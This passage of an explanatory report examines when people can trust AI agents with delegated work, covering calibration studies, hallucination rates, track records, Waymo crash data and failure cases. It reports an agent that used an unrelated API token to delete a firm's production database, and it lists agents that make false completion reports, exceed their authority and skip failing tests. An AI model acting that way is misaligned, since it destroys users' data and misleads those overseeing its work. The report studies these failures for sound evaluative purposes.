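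Agent A is still more useful. The manager could accept the 60 contracts in its top group, expect 90% of them to be right, and give the rest to her staff. Agent B's stated confidence matches its average accuracy but doesn't help her choose between contracts. It lacks discrimination, which is how well stated confidence separates successes from failures. On the scale used earlier for ADeLe's predictions, where 0.50 is no better than guessing, Agent A scores 0.73 and Agent B 0.50. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination, because a manager with past results can learn to read Agent A's 95% as 90%, but no such adjustment would help with Agent B.

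Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had clearly improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was even underconfident on GAIA. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The best discrimination score in the tracker, averaged over both benchmarks, is 0.75. The most accurate agent scored 0.54, so its stated confidence barely helped identify which of its answers were wrong.

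### Asking a model to predict its own success

These ratings came after the work, but a manager deciding whether to delegate needs them before the work starts. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) reported that language models trained to estimate whether they knew the answer to a question did so fairly well, but that their calibration suffered on new kinds of task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 models of that period and found some ability to recognise the limits of their knowledge, though much less than people had. *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (Prato, Huang and colleagues, 2025) asked models to list everything they knew about a topic and found that large enough models showed some grasp of how much there was to list.

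*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether models can predict their own success on programming tasks, which is different from knowing facts. Models first estimated the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 short tasks, and separately attempted them. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most could tell feasible tasks from infeasible ones better than chance, but more capable models were generally no better at it. Anthropic's Claude models were the exception, with each successive model less overconfident and better at telling the two apart.

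In the second experiment, a model received nine job offers in a row. It gained $1 for each accepted job it succeeded at and lost $1 for each one it failed, so the delegation threshold was 50%. The researchers chose the jobs so that the model could do about half of them. Accepting every job would therefore earn nothing on average, the same as declining every job. The model could see all its earlier offers, decisions and results.

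Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the jobs by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. It had become no better at telling which jobs it could do, but its confidence had always been somewhat higher for those jobs, so the ones it declined were more likely than average to fail. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many jobs as before and made almost no profit. Every model still predicted a success rate above 50% after failing about half the time. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' choices were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, which suggests that overconfidence caused most of the losses.

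In the third experiment, ten models worked through 499 longer programming tasks and estimated their chance of success after every action. Only four could distinguish the tasks they would solve from those they would fail significantly better at the end than at the first step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Their early estimates were more informative than their late ones, although several of these models improved again when asked to reflect on the answer they had submitted.

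Models trained to reason at length before answering did no better in the third experiment. In the first two, the researchers had to turn this reasoning off because a model could otherwise have solved the whole task before making its prediction. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025, so later models may be more or less overconfident.

### Guessing when the answer is unknown

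An agent can also reveal its limits by declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 questions without multiple-choice options (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). When the test came out, *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one.

By the autumn of 2026, the leading models differed widely in what Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The firm's other scores for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 imply a rate of about 50%.

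A rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of the model's answers were false. The denominator contains only the questions that the model did not answer correctly:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined).

A model that got 95% of the questions right and guessed wrongly on the rest would have a rate of 100%, while one that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

The rate therefore needs to be read together with accuracy. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 48 for Claude Opus 5.5. It reports 66% accuracy for Claude Opus 5.5 at a slightly lower effort setting. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, we can estimate how each model handled the questions.

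| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Right, among full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66% | 18% | 16% | 79% |

Claude Opus 5.5 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but its answers were less trustworthy. For questions like these, Gemini is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

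A low rate doesn't prove that a model identifies its limits accurately. Gemini 4 Carbon may have declined some questions it would have answered correctly, and the test doesn't count those separately. The questions also test recall of facts, whereas the manager's agent can read the contract, so it could overlook an amendment even if it rarely invents facts.

### Reports of finished work

A manager who delegates a long task often sees only the agent's summary of what it did. If the agent is overconfident, its summary may make the results look better than they are, so the manager has to check both the summary and the work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most tests of AI research use narrow tasks whose results are easy to verify. An inflated summary does little harm on those tasks because readers can check it against the score, but a manager who asked for a report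 on which suppliers to keep has no such score.

### How well people know their own limits

People are not very good at judging their own abilities either. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses covering academic, medical, sporting and vocational skills, among others. The average correlation between people's ratings of their own ability and their measured performance was 0.29. On the bell-curve assumption used earlier for hiring scores, the one of two people who rated himself higher would perform better about 59% of the time. The correlation was stronger when people rated a specific skill instead of a broad one, and when the task was familiar or simple.

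This correlation can't be fairly compared with the discrimination scores for AI agents, because it compares different people. It shows whether those who think they are good at contracts really are better than their colleagues, not whether one employee can tell which of his own forty contracts he has misread. An employee could misjudge how he ranks in the office and still know which clause confused him.

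Studies that give people and models the same questions offer a better comparison. Barkan and colleagues had no human participants, but they cite a study by Cash and colleagues that used trivia and hand-drawn pictures. In that study, the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as people's did, or better. In the quiz by Hou and colleagues, people's stated confidence was closer to their success rate than the models' was, and more informative. The results evidently depend on the questions and the models, and neither study involved a job lasting several hours. Experience of long jobs doesn't guarantee good judgment about them, since METR's programmers still believed that AI had saved them time after it had slowed them down.

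Barkan and colleagues cite evidence that most people are poorly calibrated but a small fraction are very well calibrated. A manager who has worked with someone for years may know how well calibrated that person is. She can learn the same about an agent if she keeps its past estimates and results and the supplier doesn't change the system.

### When a request for help is a usable signal

An employee who says "I'm not sure about this one" warns his manager about one particular contract. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that evaluators should treat an AI system's warnings the same way. If a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person, they count that as reliable behaviour, not a failure.

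The value of such warnings depends on how often they accompany tasks that would have gone wrong. For example, an agent that would get 95% of contracts right on its own might unnecessarily flag a tenth of those.

| Share of errors flagged | Contracts returned to the manager | Errors among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5.0% |
| 37% | 11% | 3.6% |
| 83% | 14% | 1.0% |

In the top row, the agent flags contracts at random, so reading them only lets the manager correct those few herself. The bottom row would meet her 99% threshold for contracts that could renew at great cost. If the agent's confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, the bottom row requires a discrimination of about 0.94, while the best score in the Princeton tracker, 0.75, would produce the middle row. On these assumptions, the agents tested up to May 2026 would reduce the risk by asking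 for help, but not enough to make high-stakes work safe to delegate.

She could ask the agent to flag more contracts, which would catch more errors but leave her with more to read. Showing it the results of its earlier work may also help, as it did with Claude Sonnet 3.5 in the job-offer experiment. That model could see its whole history, so the benefit might disappear in a new session without that history.

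Many tests also reward a model for guessing, because they give it no more credit for declining to answer than for a wrong answer. An employee may keep quiet because he thinks asking will make him look incompetent. His manager can change that by thanking him for a good question. With the agent, she can state the consequences of an error in the instructions and then test whether this changes which contracts it flags.

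The most useful request from either of them is one she can check. If it is "Page 7 is missing" or "these two clauses give different dates", she knows where to look and can see within a minute whether it is true. A bare statement of 70% confidence means little until she has compared many such statements with the results. A contract that comes back without a question is harder to interpret, since the agent may have understood everything or missed a problem. To find out which, she has to check some of the contracts it did not flag.

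## Performance records of AI systems in use

A manager can start a track record for her AI agent by checking some of the contracts it returned without raising a question and writing down what she finds. The record covers her own documents and the agent's actual tools and instructions, which few public tests can reproduce. She has to read it differently from an employee's record, though, because the results may come from thousands of copies working at once and may describe a version that the supplier has since replaced.

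### Pooling results from many copies

Suppose the manager gets ten scanned contracts a month. She would need about two and a half years to see the 299 correct results in a row that her strictest threshold requires. Fifty firms of the same size, using the same agent and sharing their results, would need less than three weeks. The firms can't combine their clerks' results this way, because each clerk is a different person, and employers often take years to learn what one clerk can do. Corrections to the agent also spread faster, because a supplier can fix a fault in every copy at once, while each clerk has to find out about amendments himself.

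Such pooled records are hard to assemble. The supplier handles requests from all its customers but usually can't tell whether a renewal date was right, and each customer can find only its own errors. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company has no reliable way to tell which requests from a customer's agent belong to the same task, so for most customers it can analyse single actions but not whole tasks. The fifty firms may also give the agent different instructions and tools, in which case they are using different systems.

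A large pooled record can also contain less information than its size suggests. Suppose it covers 10,000 contracts, made up of 200 on each of 50 suppliers' templates. Contracts on the same template tend to succeed or fail together. If *n* is the total number of results, *m* the number per template and ρ the correlation between two results on the same template, the record is worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

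independent results. With ρ at 0.5, the 10,000 contracts are worth about 100. Another 10,000 on the same templates would add almost nothing, while 10,000 on 50 new templates would double the record's value. A supplier that advertises millions of completed tasks should therefore say how varied they were.

### Mistakes that copies and rival models share

Suppose a large supplier starts printing amendments on the back page of its contracts, and 1,000 customers each have to read one of these contracts. If each customer's clerk has a 5% chance of missing the amendment, about 50 customers will enter the wrong date. If the customers all use the same agent, and it reliably skips back pages, all 1,000 will enter the wrong date. Over many contract templates, the agent might make no more errors than the clerks, but its errors would affect all the customers at once, and none of them would learn of the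 problem from another's correct table.

An error can also spread when AI systems build on one another's work. In October 2026 OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. The company also revised fourteen others that day. Because one error led to all three withdrawals, counting them as separate failures would overstate how often the model makes such mistakes, though counting them once would understate the damage.

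Checking one model's answers with a model from a different company helps less than one might hope, because the two often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs were different.

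This limits what the manager can conclude when two agents agree. Suppose each gets 95% of contracts right, and she reads only those on which they disagree. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on just 0.25% of contracts, and they would seldom choose the same wrong date. But if the second agent repeats half of the first one's errors, 2.5% of all contracts will enter her table with a wrong date, which is too many when she needs 99% accuracy. She can't tell from the 60% figure which case she is in, because it applies only to questions that both models got wrong. She needs to know how often the second agent is wrong on those of her own contracts that the first got wrong.

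People also make the same mistakes as each other, especially if the same person trained them or the clause is ambiguous. But in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, people correctly answered some questions that GPT-5-mini got wrong, even though they were much less accurate overall. A weaker checker who makes different mistakes from the AI system can be more useful than a stronger one who makes the same mistakes.

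### What a new version keeps of the old record

Users have complained about sudden changes in AI products since soon after ChatGPT's release. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested the March and June 2023 versions of ChatGPT's models. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve, while the cheaper GPT-3.5 improved a great deal. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

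The programming result arose because the June version of GPT-4 had started to put formatting marks around its code. Someone copying the code by hand would leave the marks out, but software that ran the whole answer automatically would fail. At a firm with such software, most of the tasks that had previously succeeded would have failed, even though the model's ability to program may not have declined at all. Many readers nevertheless took the findings as proof that GPT-4 had become less able. The Claude Code episode of 2026 shows that a product can still get worse in ordinary use without any change to its model's weights.

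A new version of a model can be better on average and still fail at tasks the old version did well, which researchers call negative flips. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues at Apple (2024) treat these failures as a problem in their own right, because users must relearn what a model can do after each update. They trained an add-on to help a new model succeed where the old one had, which removed up to 40% of the negative flips between two generations of Meta's Llama models.

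Negative flips may hurt careful managers most. Suppose the old agent fails on 5 contracts in 100, all of them scans with handwritten amendments. Knowing this, a manager gives those five to her staff, and the agent makes no errors on the other 95. The new version reads handwriting perfectly but confuses day and month in 3 typed contracts. Its average accuracy has risen from 95% to 97%, but if she divides the work as before, she will get 3 errors in the 95 contracts she gives the agent, where she used to get none.

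An older system's record can also lead people to underestimate a new one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model. Each was randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer one, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Someone relying on the Opus 4.6 record would have allowed nearly twice as much time as the job needed. The pilot covered a single task and measured people working with the models, so it can't show how much better Fable 5 is on its own.

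Old results are still useful after an update, since successive versions usually have a lot in common. One compromise is to count each old result as a fraction of a new one. Suppose the old agent got 950 of 1,000 contracts right, and the new version gets 30 of its first 40. If the manager adds the results together, her estimate is 94%, and she will hardly notice the drop in performance. If she counts twenty old results as one new one, the old record becomes 47.5 successes in 50, and her estimate falls to 86%. The right fraction depends on how much earlier updates changed the results, which she can know only if she recorded which version produced each result.

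### OpenAI's figures on research tasks given to agents

Few companies publish success rates for work they have delegated. OpenAI has done so for its own researchers, first in *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, and then in a second report with the same main title, released on November 18. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the later figures for tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

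| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates. From August 1 to October 18, the estimated rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, which means watching for problems while a model trains, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. Under the delegation rule, a 79% chance of success is enough if the harm from an undetected error is less than about 3.8 times the benefit of a success. A 25% chance is enough only if the harm is less than a third of the benefit. But some failures, such as code that doesn't run, are easy to detect and cause little harm beyond the lost time, so delegating the serving code could still make sense for a researcher who checks it.

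These success rates are estimates. For the September report, an AI classifier, a system that sorts cases into categories, looked for evidence of what had happened and judged whether the agent had succeeded, without anyone asking each researcher whether the task was done. Task length was also an estimate of how long a person would take. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome remained uncertain. The November comparison used an updated method, so these details may not all apply to it, but they are possible sources of error in such figures.

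Leaving out uncertain cases could change the measured success rate considerably. If 30 of 100 tasks had unclear outcomes and the agent succeeded at 46% of the other 70, its overall success rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The qualities that make an outcome clear enough for a computer to score may also make the task easier. And if the classifier misses some of the same errors as the agent, as rival models often do, it will count some failures as successes.

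The word "unaided" also matters. In the September data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention in the previous six months. A researcher who corrected the agent may have been entirely satisfied with the result. Counting such a task as a success measures what people and agents achieve together. If the manager with the contracts plans to read only the finished table, she needs the figure that excludes these tasks, because it measures what agents achieve without help.

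Staff also chose which tasks to delegate. At the two rates above, the overall success rate would be 52% if researchers gave agents equal numbers of monitoring and serving-code tasks. If they then shifted to four monitoring tasks for every serving-code task, it would rise to 68% with no change in the agents. If they instead became more ambitious and assigned four serving-code tasks for every monitoring task, it would fall to 36%. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assign, so the rise from 23% to 46% may reflect changes in the choice of work as well as better agents.

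Better choices of work would still be useful, because they would mean that researchers had learned something about where the agents' abilities end. But a new user who delegated whatever came up shouldn't expect to match the researchers' success rate. To separate the effect of better choices from that of better agents, OpenAI could have October's agents attempt a random sample of the tasks that researchers delegated in March. It could also record the tasks that researchers considered delegating but kept.

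### Growing trust in Claude Code

Suppliers can more easily measure how much freedom people give an agent than whether they are right to give it. Anthropic's autonomy study used data on Claude Code from late 2025 and early 2026. At that time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could turn on full automatic approval. They could also interrupt the agent while it worked. In the study, a turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.

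| | Less experienced users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20%, below 50 sessions | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5%, at around 10 sessions | About 9% |

The two rows show experienced users trusting an agent more but also interrupting it more. Anthropic suggests that this is because they supervise differently, letting the agent run and stepping in when it needs redirecting rather than approving every step. Users who approve each action have little need to interrupt, because they can stop the agent by refusing permission.

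Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. About 35% of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Anthropic notes that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions.

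All these figures describe behaviour, and they fit more than one account of trust. Users who reach 750 sessions are those who kept using the product, so some may have approved everything automatically from the start, while disappointed users left. More interruptions could reflect sharper judgment, harder tasks, or more mistakes to interrupt. Anthropic itself raises the possibility of harder tasks, and adds that the default settings push new users towards approving each step.

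Approval rates are no better as evidence, because careful and careless reviewers can have the same rate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. If 3 requests in every 100 were harmful, a user who refused exactly those three would approve 97%, but so would a user who refused three at random and stopped, on average, only 3% of the harmful ones. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably safe and routine, but takes the high rate as a sign that reviewing them can become a habit. It says that auto mode, which lets the agent continue without asking each time, matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, though manual review may be a low standard if users approve nearly everything.

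Showing that trust is justified requires comparing it with results. The autonomy study's closest evidence is a finding about Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Justified trust would look like this, but Claude judged both how hard a task was and whether it had succeeded, and these users work for the company that makes Claude.

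The study also concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It bases this partly on comparing Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of nearly five hours with the longest turns in Claude Code, which last about 42 minutes. Anthropic says the two aren't directly comparable. The time horizon is also set at a 50% success rate, so someone who needs 95% would be right to give the agent much shorter tasks, and her caution would look like unused capacity in the data.

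Reports that users are assigning bigger tasks also don't show whether the AI did them well. OpenAI found that in May 2026 more than 70% of users of its programming agent Codex asked for at least one task that would take a person over an hour, but this counts only requests. A firm could test whether its own users' trust is justified by having someone check a random sample of automatically approved work without knowing how it was approved. It could then compare the error rate with the threshold for that kind of task. If errors stayed below the threshold as automatic approval became more common, the increased trust would be justified.

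### Waymo's record on the road

The performance of self-driving taxis is much better documented than that of office agents, because crashes are easier to count than bad writing and human drivers provide a comparison. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Both counts include crashes regardless of fault, so nobody has to judge who caused them.

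By this measure, Waymo's cars were in 841 fewer crashes that injured someone, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95%. Three months earlier, in an update covering 220 million miles, Waymo (2026) had reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off. The reductions are larger still for pedestrians and cyclists, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026).

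If the 841 crashes avoided are 82% of what human drivers would have had, people would have had about 1,025 crashes and Waymo had about 185. An earlier analysis by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues covered 7.14 million miles to October 2023. It found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers. That was an 85% reduction, but it was based on about 3 Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had 20. If we allow only for chance in Waymo's own count, the true reduction could have been between about 56% and 97%. With 185 crashes, the range narrows to between 79% and 84%. The estimate has hardly changed in almost three years, but the extra miles have made it much more precise.

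No individual driver could build up such a record. Waymo equates 220 million miles with more than 250 lifetimes of driving, so at the human crash rate a person would have about three injury crashes in a lifetime, far too few to tell a good driver from a lucky one. Waymo's fleet now covers nearly 60 lifetimes of driving every three months. At its present crash rate, it would have about 12 injury crashes a month, or about 23 if a software update doubled the risk. Waymo would probably notice the increase within a month or two, though people would be hurt in the meantime.

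An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found a smaller advantage. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, a reduction of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). This need not contradict Waymo's figures, because the reduction depends on which crashes are counted. Kusano and colleagues had also found a smaller gap for all crashes reported to the police, with Waymo's rate about half the human one. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that data on self-driving cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. This is a reason for caution about the exact percentage, but a sorting error would have to be very large to reverse a threefold difference.

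The comparison also depends on the human benchmark, an average that includes drunk, exhausted and teenage drivers. A sober, careful driver has a lower risk than that average, so taking a Waymo instead of driving would reduce her risk by less than 82%. The average is more useful to a city deciding whether to allow the cars, as long as the rides replace trips by typical drivers.

The record's main limit is where the cars drive. They travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), and the company has described its human benchmarks as covering surface streets, not motorways. Within those limits, the record firmly supports the conclusion that the cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers. It can't show how they would do on an unmapped mountain road in snow. A person who has driven safely in Phoenix for ten years might also struggle there,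 but we know roughly how, because we know how other people from warm cities cope with snow.

Even inside the operating area, 271 million miles is too few to compare death rates reliably. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so average driving over that distance would produce only about three, and a difference of one or two could easily be luck.

The record is also uneven between cities. Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area account for 89% of the miles, Austin for 8% and Atlanta for 3%. At Waymo's average rate, the 8.6 million miles in Atlanta would include about 6 injury crashes. Even twice that rate would barely change the overall figure, so the average can hide a poor record in one city. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception in the insurers' study. For somebody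 deciding whether to take a robotaxi in Austin, the Austin figures are a better guide than the national average, which is useful only for filling in what they leave uncertain.

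## Reports of delegation that failed

Most reports of AI agents going wrong describe only the failure, whereas Waymo publishes the miles its cars have driven as well as their crashes, and OpenAI's completion rates count successes as well as failures. If ten firms say that an agent deleted their data, they could be ten out of 10,000 that gave agents similar work or ten out of 10 million, because few people post online when an agent does such work without deleting anything. A case report can prove that a kind of failure happens, and a detailed one can show what made it possible, but neither can show how often it happens. The report also often comes from only one party, who may have written it before knowing the outcome.

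### The PocketOS database

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, had an AI agent doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. The agent was the code editor Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage unit that holds a database.

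To do this, the agent needed permission from Railway, the company that hosted the data. The agent searched for an API token, a string of characters that lets software give commands to a service, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete data. The volume turned out to hold both the live customer data and its backups, and the agent deleted everything in nine seconds. In *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), Crane says he was watching from his computer at the time.

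Crane published his account about 30 hours later. He had restored a three-month-old backup and was helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that the data came back two days after he published, apparently in full. Railway had kept separate backups for disasters. Yet the entry in the OECD's public register of AI incidents, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists "significant data loss". Another register, the AI Incident Database, includes a news story based on Crane's post in its entry, *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026). Someone who found the case in both registers might think several witnesses had confirmed it.

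Railway confirmed the main events. But in the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab disputes Crane's claim that every Railway token gives access to everything. He says Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, though he admits that its design didn't make the right choice obvious.

Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken a rule against destructive commands. Crane presents this as a confession, but the answer may not describe what produced the command. A language model writes such an answer from the conversation so far, which by then showed the damage. The rule it quoted was about git, a program that tracks changes to code, and didn't mention databases. Most employees would understand that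 a rule against destroying code history also covers destroying a customer database.

### Whether an employee could have done the same damage

Crane's trust in the agent was only one of the things that went wrong.

| What went wrong | Could it also have let an employee delete the data? |
|---|---|
| The agent tried to fix a login problem by deleting a volume, without asking | Yes, but an employee would probably have asked first |
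| The token allowed far more than its purpose required | Yes |
| Railway's API deleted the volume at once, with no confirmation | Yes, for an employee using the API |
| The backups that PocketOS could reach were on the same volume | Yes |

Only the top row concerns a wrong prediction of ability. Abdelwahab argues that people know "production" and "staging" mean different things, and that they stop and ask for help after a mistake, while agents tend to carry on. This is plausible, but he works for Railway, whose API carried out the deletion, and tired engineers also confuse the two environments. A clearer difference is that an employee would probably have used Railway's dashboard, which allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, while the API allowed none.

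Railway has since added the same delay to the API, which lowers the delegation threshold. If a routine task saves PocketOS $50 and a permanent deletion would cost it $100,000, *a* is 2,000 and the threshold is 99.95%. Crane would need about 6,000 trials without a deletion to be 95% confident that the agent met it. If he can undo the deletion and the interruption costs $500, *a* falls to 10, the threshold to 91% and the number of trials to 32.

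PocketOS was also lucky that the agent deleted a whole volume. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer who had lost the contents of a database asked for the same kind of recovery and was told that the two cases were very different, because Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a whole volume.

Such reports have continued with newer models. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes a case from July in which Claude Opus 5 confused a live database with a test one, and backups saved only part of the data. We can't tell from these cases whether the newer model makes this mistake more or less often than Opus 4.6.

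### Klarna's customer service chats

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, began using an AI assistant built with OpenAI for customer service in early 2024. After one month, Klarna reported that the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. Customers were as satisfied with it as with people. They made 25% fewer repeat inquiries and resolved their issues in under 2 minutes, down from 11.

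In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, gave a less favourable account, telling Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality", according to Fortune (2025). Klarna began recruiting people so that customers could always reach a human being. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Siemiatkowski hoped the new remote staff would eventually replace a few thousand outsourced workers. Klarna kept using its AI assistant, which was still handling two-thirds of inquiries, and the company still reported 25% fewer repeat issues, according to 10minhotel's *Klarna changes its AI tune and again recruits humans for customer service*.

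Siemiatkowski's comment is a judgment rather than a measurement, but it is compatible with the good results from 2024. The assistant and the staff may have handled different kinds of chat, so their average ratings could be equal despite a large difference in quality. In this invented example, customers rate each chat out of 5.

| | AI assistant: share of its chats | Rating | Staff: share of their chats | Rating |
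|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 90% | 4.5 | 60% | 4.5 |
| Disputes | 10% | 2.5 | 40% | 4.0 |
| **All chats** | | **4.3** | | **4.3** |

The assistant matches the staff overall but is much worse at disputes. A company that relied on the overall result in the bottom row might hand disputes over to the assistant as well. The number of repeat inquiries can also be misleading, because customers who give up don't write again.

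Some customers may also want a person even when the assistant can solve their problem. Finextra describes Klarna's new hiring as an acknowledgment of this. If that was the main reason for the hiring, Klarna may have misjudged its customers' preferences rather than the assistant's ability.

By 2026 Klarna was using both people and AI, and the AI's share of the work had not shrunk. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports that by early 2026 the company said its assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time staff. In November, Klarna announced a personal assistant available through WhatsApp and iMessage (*From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026).

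### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot on its inquiries line. The bank had told the Finance Sector Union that the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Union members said calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer the phone, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank reversed the cuts.

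The bank admitted it was wrong to declare the jobs redundant, Information Age reported. It said its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", according to HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, and it let the affected staff keep their jobs, move to another role or leave. It also began a review of its internal processes, The Market Online reported. These accounts all date from August 2025, so they don't cover how the bank was using the bot in 2026.

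Both sides could have been right about the calls. If customers made 50,000 calls a week before the bot arrived and 53,000 afterwards, and the bot dealt with 2,000, the staff would have 51,000 to answer. That would be 2,000 fewer than without the bot, but 1,000 more than before it arrived.

The bank's figure of 2,000 calls a week also looks small for 45 jobs. It works out to about 44 calls per person, so each call would have to take about 50 minutes to fill a 37.5-hour week. The bank may have had other reasons for some of the cuts, and the figure comes from the union's account of what the bank had said. None of these reports says that the bot handled its calls badly. The bank seems to have misjudged how much work would be left for people.

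### What users of AI agents complain about

*Babysitting AI Agents*, published in October 2026, collects failures on a much larger scale. The researchers gathered 163,487 posts, mostly about programming, written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They used these to define 23 kinds of failure in seven groups, then had a language model search the posts for them. The model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. It was usually right when it identified a failure, but it missed about a third of those that human readers found.

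| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Runs on without making progress |
| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | Ignores an explicit instruction |
| False reports | 17.3% | Claims to have updated a file it never changed |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Changes things outside the task |
| Social behaviour | 6.8% | Agrees with the user against the evidence |
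| Exposing information | 2.5% | Reveals customers' names |
| Gaming the measure of success | 1.9% | Skips failing tests so that the rest pass |

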